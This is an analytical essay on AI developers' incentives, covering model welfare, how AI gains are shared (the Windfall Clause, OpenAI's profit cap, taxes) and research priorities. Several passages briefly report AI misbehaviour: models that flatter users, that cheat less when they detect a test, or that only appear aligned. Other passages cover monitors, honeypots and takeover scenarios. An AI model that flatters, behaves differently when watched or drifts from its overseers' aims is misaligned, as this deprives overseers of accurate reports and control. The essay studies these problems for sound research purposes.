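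Unlike a caged hen, an AI system can also answer questions about how it finds its work. Its answers would be much more useful as evidence if developers didn't train models on what to say about themselves. Evidence about hens is better in this respect, because farmers don't train them to hide pain and biologists can compare their nerves and behaviour with those of other animals.

A developer can also shape what a model wants. A digital mind that enjoyed processing insurance claims might not need protection from the work. But developers won't necessarily use this ability for the mind's benefit. Poultry breeders used their great influence over chickens to produce birds that grow so fast that many have trouble walking. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if buyers want compliant AI workers, an unusually compliant mind could be copied into an enormous exploited underclass, with every copy agreeing to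 its treatment.

### Whether alignment can wrong the system

Bradley and Saad argue that making AI safe could itself be mistreatment. They imagine a company in 2080 that builds Emma, a working computer model of a human brain, from scans of thousands of volunteers. To see how she would behave if she were free, the company tricks her into thinking she has escaped. It erases her memory and adjusts her mind when she makes a choice it dislikes. It finds that she does office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a holiday, so it keeps returning her to that state. She goes through about ten million subjective years of this before the first customers can use her.

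Bradley and Saad count ten possible wrongs in the story:

- creating Emma purely for use
- destroying failed versions of her
- making her suffer
- deceiving her
- brainwashing her
- watching her constantly
- exploiting her labour
- confining her
- stunting her abilities
- giving her no say in the rules she lives under

They add that a mind unlike a human one might suffer in ways nobody has thought of. Several items on the list resemble ordinary safety work on today's models. A honeypot test deceives the model, a monitor reads its reasoning, and training changes its goals. Customers who want controllable models have good reason to pay for all of these, so if a model were a moral patient, they would be funding some of its mistreatment.

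One reply is that the developer could make the system's life good overall. Bradley and Saad answer with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in which someone who steals $1,000 from a colleague still wrongs her, even if he once helped her get a large pay rise. A happy life for the final version also doesn't help the earlier versions that the company deleted.

A developer might also argue that a less careful rival would otherwise build such a system first. But if every company reasons this way, each contributes to the race it uses as a justification. The argument that an unaligned system would endanger humanity is harder to answer, and Bradley and Saad accept that developers have strong reason to align such a system once it exists. They would prefer developers to delay building one until it is known how to treat it properly.

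Perhaps the system could want what its makers want. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine a conscious space probe whose deepest wish is to dive into the sun and send back data. Bradley and Saad reply that developers can't install such wishes from the start. Because developers shape a system's values gradually, any consent comes after much of the treatment it is supposed to justify. Bostrom and Shulman, however, think that designing an AI's motivations isn't generally wrong. They want developers to create minds that would approve of having been created, and to avoid creating miserable minds even if those minds would approve.

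This last reply seems more convincing for language models than for Emma. She has a human mind with wishes that the company overrides. It is much less clear that a language model has any wishes before training gives it some. Anthropic makes a related point when it compares Claude's training with the way nature and upbringing form a person's character. But later rounds of training change a model that already behaves as if it had values, so the reply applies to only part of training.

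Bradley and Saad think that even a 1% chance that the system has interests like a human's would require a developer to justify this treatment. If ten million copies each had a 1% chance of suffering, the expected number of victims would be 100,000. But the copies would probably all have experiences or all lack them, so the developer would face a 1% chance of ten million victims and a 99% chance of none.

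### When care pays for itself

Some precautions are worth taking even for a developer that doubts its models feel anything. Anthropic thinks a model with a secure, stable character will behave more predictably, which customers want anyway. *Section 5*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview assessment, says that distress may cause a model to act against its developer's intentions. "Distress" here can mean a state that changes behaviour, whether or not the model feels it. *Anthropic Is Taking AI Welfare Seriously* suggests that treating the model with apparent care may also improve its conversations with users.

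Caring for its models may also help a developer recruit and keep staff, since researchers who suspect that their experiments could hurt a model may prefer an employer that checks for harm. Nobody has measured how much this is worth, but keeping even one senior researcher this way would probably cover the cost of storing every model the developer had ever released.

Bostrom and Shulman propose saving the states of early AI systems so that people can compensate them later, once strict safety measures are no longer necessary. This would let a developer keep tight control now and decide later what it owes the systems. Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights leaves room for such compensation. Keeping the promise costs little today, but whoever runs the company later would have to decide whether to fund the compensation itself.

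Honest reports from models could be the most valuable overlap. A coding agent that reports when a task is impossible spares its customer a faked result, and a model that can describe its own internal states accurately would be easier to check for hidden aims. In 2025 Anthropic's Jack Lindsey tested this ability by planting a concept, such as loudness, in a model's internal activity and asking whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. The result shows a limited, unreliable ability to report on internal states, but it does not show whether the model feels them.

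Training a model to deny having feelings could undermine this kind of honesty. In another 2025 experiment, researchers suppressed a language model's internal features associated with deception and role-play, and the model claimed to have experiences much more often. Its usual denials may be partly a performance, or the change may have made it more agreeable or disrupted it in some other way. Developers have a commercial reason to find out which, because a model that has learned to give the expected answer about itself may also give the expected answer when someone asks whether it finished a job.

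## The distribution of gains: what competition passes on and what owners keep

People collect the money AI models generate, whether or not the models have interests of their own. Competing developers pass part of the value to customers by cutting prices, and owners receive another part through profits and rising share prices. A developer has to keep its prices competitive or lose customers, but no similar pressure makes its owners share what they earn.

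### What customers gain

The cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark has fallen about 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They looked for the cheapest way to reach a set score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

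The price has fallen by an average of 47% a quarter since 2023, according to the full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026). The decline is fastest, at 66% a quarter, when a model has just reached a new level, and slows to 32% two years later. This may be because a developer can charge a premium for a new ability until its rivals catch up. Rivals tend to catch up quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open models that run on a home computer a year or less behind the leading ones.

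How fast the cost of a correct answer falls depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which it fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of maths problems and only 3.2-fold on another. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article suggested that investors fund some of the decline by covering developers' losses. Another reader pointed out that businesses also pay for retries and human checking, and expected those costs to fall more slowly.

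Still, customers are getting a lot more for their money. A law firm that spent $13,000 a month on AI contract review could get the same quality a year later for about $1,000. If its competitors save as much, the firm will probably have to pass some of the saving on to clients. It might instead keep spending $13,000 and buy a better model, which would maintain the developer's revenue and give clients better work.

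Someone who buys little legal advice or software gains much less. Lower token prices are little help to a person who spends most of her income on rent, particularly if AI has also reduced her pay.

### How income moves from workers to owners

Whether AI reduces pay depends largely on how easily it can replace people. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) set out the mechanism in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. In their model, production needs physical machines and instructions for running them, and both people and AI can supply the instructions. One version of the model measures the combined supply as

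S = (βH^ω + (1−β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)

Here H is human thinking work, AI is the amount of work AI does, and β is the weight on the human part. The exponent ω measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other, and at ω = 1 they are perfect substitutes. When ω is below zero, both are required, as carpentry requires both a carpenter and a saw.

Suppose people and AI start with equal amounts of work and equal weights, so each earns half the income from instructions. AI's work then grows 100-fold while people's stays the same. If the supply of physical machines keeps pace with S, the formula gives these results:

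| How AI relates to human work | People's share of the income from instructions | Total output | People's total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool they need to use (ω = −1) | 99% | doubles | rises 3.9-fold |
| An easy substitute (ω = 0.5) | 9% | rises 30-fold | rises 5.5-fold |
| A perfect substitute (ω = 1) | 1% | rises 50-fold | unchanged |

In the second case, people's share of income collapses, yet their pay rises more than in the first. Wages can therefore rise even as workers' share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that American workers' share of income fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. It estimates that more automation would lower the share further and raise average wages, although automation could also widen inequality and reduce pay in some industries.

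The assumption about physical machines matters a great deal because if chips and robots remain scarce while AI can supply almost unlimited instructions, their owners can charge more for them. Growiec and colleagues expect this to happen once AI can do every essential task. The owners' share of income would then rise towards 100%, and workers might lose in absolute terms too.

Few people own much of this capital. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, 2025) compares inequality in American income and wealth using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares.

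Small investors also tend to buy in late. Private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Anthropic's value rose about thirtyfold between mid-2025 and its first day of public trading, and for nearly all of that time ordinary savers could invest in the company only indirectly, for example through shares in Amazon or Google.

### People who are neither customers nor shareholders

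Suppose a translation agency starts paying a developer $3,000 a year for a model and stops hiring a freelancer it used to pay $40,000 a year. To compensate her in full, the developer would have to pay her more than 13 times what it receives from the agency. She doesn't buy the model or own shares in the company, so she can't reward the developer for helping her or punish it for refusing.

Most of her loss is somebody else's gain, unlike the harm done by an accident. The agency saves $37,000, and its clients may get cheaper translations. Withdrawing the model would eliminate that saving. In principle, the agency and its clients could compensate her and still be better off, but none of them has a commercial reason to do so.

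*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) similarly argues that because AI raises the economy's total output, taxes on the workers who gain most could pay for subsidies that leave every kind of worker better off. The tax rate needed rises as AI spreads and the wage gap widens. The calculation assumes that taxes don't change how much people work, so real governments would find this redistribution harder.

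As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a legal duty to consider the people its conduct materially affects, and the translator might be one of them. But under Delaware law only stockholders can enforce that duty, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

### The intelligence curse

A government could compensate her through taxes and benefits, as governments already do for many people who lose their jobs. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that the government may lose its reasons to do so. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they compare such a government to one that depends on oil revenue.

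In one account, a firm first hires fewer junior staff because AI does the simplest work more cheaply. As AI improves, the firm lays off increasingly senior staff, until perhaps only the top executives remain. It then has no reason to train anyone, and the state has less reason to pay for schools, since educated workers no longer bring in much tax.

People often reply that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine accept that parents may, but ask who will pay for the school if the parents have no income and the state gains nothing from educated children. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5% of government revenue in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

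Norway is also the main counterexample. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per citizen. The country was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study in which fairly democratic states generally escaped the political damage that oil did elsewhere. That is encouraging for rich democracies that develop AI, but Drago and Laine are less hopeful because few states are as well run as Norway and the number of strong democracies has been shrinking.

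Autocrats sometimes share wealth too. Oman's rulers built a welfare state partly because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine expect this pressure to weaken with advanced AI, since a ruler with better surveillance and cheap armed drones has less to fear from an uprising.

*Position* (2026) argues that governments should tax AI tokens before they lose interest in their citizens. Some of its evidence is poor. It says that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong and hard to reconcile with Oman's welfare state. The tax also has a drawback, because a government that relies on it depends on AI companies for its revenue, which is the condition the curse describes.

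The curse is strongest if people's work becomes nearly worthless. Trammell and Patel think owners will eventually receive almost all income. In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), an economist replies that this would happen only if people had no advantage left in any task, or if capital kept growing faster than labour forever. The second condition requires new machines to remain profitable however many there already are.

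Fast progress makes it harder for owners to take nearly all income, because it makes existing machines obsolete. Suppose a $100,000 server loses 30% of its value each year as better ones arrive, and savers want a 4% return. The server has to earn $34,000 a year to be worth buying. As servers become more common, each new one adds less, and people stop buying them once a new one would earn under $34,000. Owners might then receive 60% or 70% of income. That would be a very large change, but workers would still have enough income for a government to tax.

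The reply is more convincing about the next few decades than about a world where robots can build and repair each other cheaply. Even if workers as a group keep a third of national income, that doesn't help people whose own work loses its value.

Another reply is that supporting everyone would take only a small share of a much larger economy. If American output grew tenfold, from about $30 trillion a year to $300 trillion, a 1% tax on it would raise about $8,800 a year for each of 340 million people. But Drago and Laine's argument is about motive, and a government that no longer needs its citizens might not give them even 1%.

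### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that AI developers commit to sharing very large profits before they earn them. A company would sign a binding contract to give away part of its profits if they ever reached roughly 1% of world output in a year.

The payments rise in steps, like income tax. O'Keefe and colleagues offer their rates only as an illustration and think the best rates might be quite different. If world output is $120 trillion and a developer makes a pre-tax profit of $2 trillion, it would owe:

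| Part of the profit | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| First $120 billion (up to 0.1% of world output) | 0% | $0 |
| Next $1.08 trillion (0.1% to 1%) | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| Remaining $800 billion (1% to 10%) | 20% | $160 billion |
| Anything above $12 trillion (over 10%) | 50% | $0 |

The total is $170.8 billion, or 8.5% of the profit. A developer that made $100 billion in profit would owe nothing, so the clause would do very little if AI only made some people rich and others unemployed.

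A promise to give away part of any enormous future profits costs a company little if it is made early. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1% chance of making $5 trillion a year starting in 2060, which would oblige it to give away about $488 billion annually. After discounting for the delay and the low odds, they put the cost of the promise at about $650 million. For a company with a 50% chance, the same calculation gives a cost of more than $32 billion, so a developer that waits until it expects to win has much more reason to refuse.

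Lawyers would have to write the promise so that a company couldn't evade it. A company might move its profits to a subsidiary, so the contract would have to cover the whole group. It might sell the valuable model to a company that never signed, but the sale price would count as profit, so the seller would still owe the payment. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that clever companies would find other ways to avoid paying.

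*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) suggests that companies could benefit from signing such a clause. It uses the racing model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which teams give up safety for speed. Sharing the winnings makes victory less valuable, so the teams take fewer risks. If they sign before anyone has a clear lead, the clause can in theory make the race fully safe and raise every company's expected payoff.

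Gan's model gives a similar result. If a clause took half the commercial prize, the prize would make up a third of what the developers keep. The cut in cumulative hazard that each developer requires before waiting another month would then fall from about 8.3% to about 5.8%, still far above the 0.25% under a common rule.

No major developer appears to have signed such a clause.

### OpenAI's profit cap

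OpenAI came closest in 2019, when it was still a nonprofit and created a company that could take money from investors but limited what they could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit would get anything beyond that. If a $10 million investment would otherwise have paid out $3 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

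The limit was weaker than it sounded. Press accounts in 2023 said that OpenAI had arranged for it to rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would raise a 100-fold limit to more than 600-fold within ten years. The limit still made it harder to raise money. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, reserved the right to halve a $40 billion investment if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of 2025.

OpenAI completed the change that October. Investors and employees now hold ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation still appoints the company's directors, and it will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. After a funding round in February 2026, OpenAI valued the foundation's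 stake at more than $180 billion, although selling new shares tends to reduce the foundation's percentage.

Whether the public lost by the exchange depends on how large OpenAI becomes. Suppose the investors' capped claims had added up to $1 trillion. If the company eventually pays out $1 trillion, the old arrangement would have given the nonprofit nothing and a 26% stake gives it $260 billion. At $5 trillion, the old arrangement would have given it $4 trillion and the stake gives it $1.3 trillion, plus whatever the extra shares bring. The two are equal at about $1.35 trillion. (The size of the capped claims is invented, since OpenAI hasn't published it.)

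The new arrangement leaves OpenAI's foundation better off if OpenAI is an ordinary success, and the foundation can start spending now. It has promised $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against AI's risks. But the cap on investors' returns was meant for the case where AI takes over much of the economy, and in that case the new arrangement leaves far more with private owners. Drago and Laine objected to the plan for this reason while OpenAI was still negotiating it.

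### Founders' pledges

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and that the company would match the employees' gifts. Sam Altman signed the Giving Pledge in 2024, years after Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Signatories promise to give away more than half their wealth during their lives or in their wills. Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, have also promised 99% of their Facebook shares to their own organisation, which can invest and lobby as well as make grants.

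The Giving Pledge is a moral promise that no court will enforce. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning research group, judged that eight of 22 deceased American signatories had kept it. The co-founders' 80% pledge also appears to depend on their word. An employee who has moved shares into a charitable fund, however, can't take them back.

A founder worth $20 billion who gives away 80% still has $4 billion, so the gift needn't change how she lives. It does mean giving up influence and leaving less to her children, which many billionaires won't do. Founders also choose which causes to fund. Funding those causes may do more good than sending a cheque to every translator displaced by AI, but the translators have no claim on the money and no say in where it goes.

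### Proposals for taxes and public funds

Some developers have asked governments to tax them. In May 2025 Amodei suggested to the news site Axios that perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model could go to the government for redistribution, and said this wasn't in his economic interest. The tax would have come to about $1 billion on the $33.2 billion Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026. In October 2025 the company published a list of policies worth studying, ranging from retraining grants to token taxes and public funds that own shares in AI companies. The more drastic measures were meant for faster disruption.

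OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, proposed a public wealth fund that would give citizens a stake in the growth of AI, and a shift in taxation from wages towards capital. Altman's 2021 proposal was more specific. Large companies would pay 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares, into a fund for all American adults. At that rate, a company worth $1.75 trillion would contribute nearly $44 billion of shares a year.

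Musk has been vaguer, predicting a "universal high income" in a world where work is optional without explaining who would pay for it. Zuckerberg rejected this kind of future in July 2025. He contrasted Meta's plan to give everyone a personal superintelligence with rivals who, as he described them, would automate all valuable work and have people live on handouts. His plan needs no tax, but it also gives people no share of Meta's profits.

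Growiec and colleagues favour policies similar to OpenAI's wealth fund. They think that once AI can do every essential task, only measures that spread the income from capital will keep reducing inequality. These measures would either give everyone some capital or tax capital to pay everyone an income. The Economic Forces reply warns against starting too early. If savers insist on 4% after tax, a 50% tax on returns rules out investments that earn less than 8%. Workers then have less equipment and earn less. This objection is strongest while employers still need workers, so a public fund that buys shares with existing revenue might be a safer start than a heavy capital tax.

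### Generosity or political insurance

A proposed tax costs a company nothing until it becomes law. A tax on every developer would do little to change any one developer's competitive position, and customers would probably pay part of it through higher prices. Developers can therefore win public goodwill by calling for taxes they don't expect to pay soon.

O'Keefe and colleagues recommend the Windfall Clause to companies partly on these grounds. They argue that it could improve recruitment, please customers and make governments less likely to impose heavy taxes or seize the company. They also describe the case of Union Minière, a Belgian company that made huge profits mining uranium in the Congo for the first atomic bombs. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, the company offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor turned it down because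 he didn't want to draw attention to the profits.

Amodei made a similar argument in his January essay. He thinks extreme inequality justifies higher taxes on moral grounds, but he also warned fellow billionaires that if they don't support a well-designed tax, an angry public will impose a worse one.

Some of the evidence is hard to explain as public relations. A pledge of 80% is much larger than a company would need for good publicity, and most employees who give away shares get no publicity. Altman also helped pay for an expensive test of his ideas, a study that gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. But OpenAI gave up its strongest existing commitment when investors objected, and its president helped finance a campaign for light regulation of AI while the company was calling for public wealth funds. Someone can consistently want few rules and high taxes, but the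 company's proposal would be more convincing if the campaign money had also supported the taxes.

Motives matter less when a promise is binding, because a developer that signs a Windfall Clause owes the same money whether it signed out of fear or kindness. The more serious weakness of fear as an incentive is that it depends on the public's ability to threaten developers. Today, voters can tax a developer and workers can strike. If Drago and Laine are right, both threats weaken as AI replaces more people, so the incentive to share would fade at about the time people came to depend on the shared gains. Anyone who doubts developers' goodwill therefore has a reason to want binding commitments early.

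### Sharing between countries

Fear of voters helps people abroad even less. Suppose an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with AI agents. The bank and the developer pay their taxes mainly in the United States, and a public wealth fund for American citizens would pay the Filipino workers nothing. Those workers can't vote for Congress, and the Philippine government can't seize a data centre in Texas.

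Growiec and colleagues show how little such a government can do. When foreigners own the AI and the machines, the income leaves the country before anyone can redistribute it. They point out that for the local population, this is the same as if the AI kept the money itself. The government could still tax local sales of tokens, as many countries tax foreign streaming services, but that would raise the price of AI for its own businesses and bring in nothing from work that had moved abroad.

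Poor countries also stand to lose their main way of catching up. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, largely by importing equipment and methods that made their plentiful labour more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop once machines can do the same work anywhere. They think only a global, steeply progressive tax on capital would prevent extreme inequality. If only one country taxes capital, investors may build their data centres elsewhere, and governments have had trouble agreeing on much smaller taxes.

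The Windfall Clause has an advantage here, because a company can promise to share with the whole world without waiting for a treaty. O'Keefe and colleagues treat global distribution as the sensible default but leave open whether the money should go equally to every person, equally to every state, or first to the poorest. They also think foreign governments would be less likely to seize the local business of a company that shares its profits worldwide, partly because other countries would object. American firms already building data centres in the Gulf states might find that protection worth paying for.

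## Whether these incentives make work on the quality of the future more neglected

If AI developers will pay to make their systems controllable, people deciding where to work or donate might do more good by focusing on another problem. This depends partly on how neglected each problem is, meaning how little effort it receives, now and in future, relative to its size. An extra researcher tends to achieve more on a neglected problem, because nobody has yet done the easiest useful work. But companies' interest alone doesn't determine neglectedness, since other people may work on problems that companies ignore, and problems that interest companies may still get too little work.

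### Critch's scores

Andrew Critch, a researcher who studies how AI could threaten human existence, made the argument in detail in 2020. He scored ten areas of AI research from 0 to 10 for how neglected they had been in 2015, were in 2020 and would be in 2030. He called the scores entirely subjective. Six of the areas bear on developers' incentives:

| Research area | What it tries to do | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 |
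|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Keep systems working when conditions change | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | Teach systems what people want | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Interpretability | Make a system's reasoning understandable to people | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Stop systems from treating groups of people unfairly | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Combine many people's preferences into one decision | 7 | 5 | 4 |
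| Accountability | Hold people and companies responsible for what their systems do | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch expected companies to take care of robustness, because they can't sell AI products that fail in new conditions. Advertisers had always needed to know what people want, so preference learning had never lacked money. He thought companies would become interested in interpretability over the following decade, once they found that understanding their systems helped them build products faster. He gave no such commercial reason for work on accountability.

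He also had a reason unrelated to neglect for avoiding preference learning. He thought progress on it, and on alignment generally, would bring powerful systems into use sooner and leave less time to negotiate treaties about them. He rated preference learning 1 out of 10 for its help in preventing human extinction or something equally bad, and rated interpretability and accountability 8 each.

Critch was still arguing about survival in a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast, where he discussed the harm that competing AI systems and their owners impose on everyone else, which he saw as the most likely source of extinction. He wanted researchers to prepare for rules that governments would eventually demand. A company can easily dismiss a rule as impossible if the method needed to meet it is ten years away, but that becomes harder once researchers have published a working method.

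### How the fields have grown

Six years later, Critch's forecast for interpretability looks accurate. One project used a language model to sort every paper accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences since 2019. It classed nine papers as AI safety in 2019 and 999 in 2026, although one of the 2026 conferences had not yet taken place. Safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. Interpretability was the largest safety topic over the whole period, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457.

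It is less clear that commercial incentives caused this growth. Google DeepMind researchers appeared on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51. Even if no paper is counted twice, these make up only about a tenth of the total. Developers also publish outside conferences and keep some work private, so the figures understate their contribution. Still, much of the published research came from people who did not work for a leading developer.

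The conference figures are a poor measure of work on accountability, since lawyers and policy researchers publish elsewhere. Staff numbers give a rough measure of policy work. One estimate put technical AI safety at about 300 full-time workers in 2022 and 600 in 2025, while the non-technical side, which includes governance and advocacy, grew from about 100 to 500. Some of the non-technical workers are employed by governments, including an estimated 50 at the European AI Office. By this measure, work with little commercial backing grew faster than technical research.

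The staff figures are rough because they come from a list of organisations with a guess for each. A researcher at one listed laboratory said it had about 18 relevant staff, while the list gave 10. Someone at a Cambridge research centre thought only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the most advanced AI.

### Critch and Christiano

In 2021 Critch argued with Paul Christiano about Critch's priorities, in a discussion of a story Critch had written in which AI systems take over running companies. At first, each company's board meets its automated chief executive regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board holds fewer of them to keep up with competitors. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, and eventually use up resources that people need to survive.

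Christiano thought the story described misaligned systems. A chief executive that keeps the board happy day to day while drifting from what the board really wants is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. Each board in his story knowingly accepts a little less of it because its rivals do the same. The problem, in his view, is that the boards have no agreement to stop. He thought one more talented researcher would help most by working out how companies and countries could reach such agreements. He said he would change his mind if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what they want.

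Christiano took this to mean that companies would try so hard that extra researchers would hardly matter. He gave four reasons to disagree:

- Few people were working on alignment at the time, so a handful more would make a large proportional difference.
- If heavy investment came later, early research and training would make it more productive, because a field is hard to expand quickly.
- AI might advance too fast for anyone to solve the problem at the last minute.
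- Customers might be content with systems that only appeared to do a good job, so commercial incentives might not produce a safe level of alignment.

Critch answered that he didn't want Christiano or other alignment researchers to change jobs, and that technology companies still needed them. He was advising newcomers, particularly people who would otherwise work on making AI more capable. This narrowed the disagreement considerably, although Christiano remained sceptical of most of the technical work on cooperation that Critch recommended.

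Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the 2016 paper on the racing model, sided with Christiano. He argued that if each government had an honest AI adviser, the adviser would warn that competition was about to kill everyone, and a few powerful states could then force companies to slow down. He thought aligning each system reasonably well with its user would remove most of the risk. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance this century that competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out.

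Later events most clearly support Christiano's point about systems that only appear aligned. OpenAI released a flattering version of ChatGPT because users liked it, and some models cheat less when they detect a test. Companies have kept trying to make their systems obey, as Critch expected, but a developer can satisfy its customers and still leave faults they never see.

Christiano was also right that few people worked on alignment in 2021. The three conferences accepted only 31 safety papers that year. But this becomes a weaker reason to work on alignment as the field grows. A newcomer who joins 600 technical researchers enlarges the field by a much smaller proportion than one who joined 50, so the same reasoning now favours smaller fields.

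The history of training from human feedback gives each of them some support. Developers built their products on the method, which shows that early alignment research can have enormous influence. The history also fits Critch's worry, because the method made language models useful enough to sell and so helped to spread them. Without it, developers might have found another way to make chatbots helpful, perhaps a year or two later, though nobody knows how long the delay would have been.

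Nobody yet knows whether late investment can catch up. The number of safety papers published each year has grown about thirtyfold since 2021, which suggests that a field can expand quickly once it attracts money and interest. But more papers don't necessarily mean more solutions, and Christiano still doubts that any single current approach would be enough to control a superintelligence.

Critch was right to worry about agreements between companies. Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause unilaterally, partly because less careful rivals would carry on, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, doesn't limit the speed of AI development. His neglect score of zero for preference learning in 2030 is a plausible forecast of how much attention companies will give the subject, but it shouldn't be read as a forecast that the problem will be solved.

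People who agree about the incentives can still disagree about what to do. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought incentives to align AI were already strong. This was the main reason he put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at only 10% without extra work by people concerned with the long-term future. He still favoured technical work on alignment over technical work on coordination, because he was more optimistic than Critch that governments and companies would handle coordination well. But he thought that for any one person, this choice mattered less than which subject interested them more.

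### Survival times flourishing

Forethought, where William MacAskill works, extended the argument to the quality of the future in 2025. Its model gives the expected value of the long-run future as

value = S × F

S is the chance of avoiding the loss of nearly everything of value this century, whether through extinction or something comparable, such as a takeover by AI with worthless goals. F is how good the future would be on average if that loss is avoided, as a share of the best that people could realistically achieve.

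Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%, so the future is worth 8% of the best achievable one. Raising S by one percentage point brings that to 8.1%, while raising F by one point brings it to 8.8%, a gain eight times as large. Forethought prefers to compare closing the same fraction of each factor's gap to 100%. The gap is 20 points for S and 90 for F, so closing 1% of the gap in F adds 36 times as much value as closing 1% of the gap in S.

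This result depends on a low F. The advantage shrinks from 36-fold to 1.9-fold if S is 65% and F is 50%, and grows to 9,801-fold if S is 99% and F is 1%. Forethought guesses that it is around 100-fold, because it thinks even a future most people would like could fall far short of what was possible. Someone who thinks a peaceful, prosperous world would be half as good as the best one will find this part of the argument much weaker.

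Forethought adds that survival work may matter most in worlds with poor prospects. As an invented example, suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with an F of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with an F of 1% and a 38% risk. Someone who prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened has a 95% chance of living in the badly run world, because 38 out of every 40 catastrophes happen there. The future they save is therefore worth 1.9% on average, rather than the 10% average across both worlds. The effect would reverse if the most dangerous worlds were also the most promising. Forethought suggests this could happen if a little computing power can support a great deal of intelligence, because AI would then be more dangerous but could also create more value.

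The case that flourishing is more neglected than survival depends on what people already want. Cutting the risk to survival by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $1 trillion or more to Americans, but hardly anyone is acting on this latent demand. Forethought expects some of it to turn into money and political attention as the dangers become more obvious. It sees no comparable demand for much of the work on flourishing. Few people would pay to make sure that humanity uses other solar systems well, or that an AI that had killed everyone would go on to do something worthwhile. Forethought guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival, accounting for both the quality and quantity of work.

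The same lack of demand makes progress harder. Persuading someone to care about digital minds means changing their values, which is harder than convincing someone who already wants to live that the danger is real. People may even resist giving AI systems rights, since doing so could cost them money. Many improvements would also need laws or treaties, whereas a single company or foundation can pay for alignment research. Forethought therefore guesses that the same effort achieves 10 to 100 times less when spent on flourishing. On these figures, the lower tractability roughly cancels out the greater neglect.

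The remaining factor is scale. With Forethought's 100-fold advantage in scale for flourishing, its ranges imply that work on flourishing is between 10 and 1,000 times as valuable as work on survival. With the 1.9-fold advantage, work on flourishing is between about a fifth and 19 times as valuable. Forethought concludes only that the two are of roughly similar priority, which is sensible because each input could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

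Forethought's estimate for tractability is its least certain. If doubling the resources spent on a typical problem solves a tenth of it, solving a tenth of a problem ten times less tractable would take about 1,000 times the resources. Forethought argues that problems this hard are fairly uncommon, and that a neglected field may turn out easier than it looks. Work on AI takeover seemed almost hopeless a decade ago, when there were hardly any organisations to join or fund. But that field took years to build, and Forethought accepts that new work on flourishing looks better if human-level AI is at least three years away. Anyone who shares Christiano's fear of an AI takeover within three years has good reason to put survival first.

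### Who else is already working on it

Developers have little commercial reason to reduce inequality, but voters, unions, tax authorities and charities have worked on it for generations. An economist who moved from alignment to inequality because AI companies ignore it would be joining many people already working on it. To find a neglected problem, she would have to look for a narrower question within inequality, such as how a country could tax AI when foreigners own all of it.

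Fairness research grew without much help from the profit motive. In Critch's table, the field's neglect score fell from 7 to 3 between 2015 and 2020. He saw this research as a response to political and social pressure, which can come from voters, journalists or a company's own staff. Public criticism can therefore attract researchers to a problem that customers wouldn't pay to solve.

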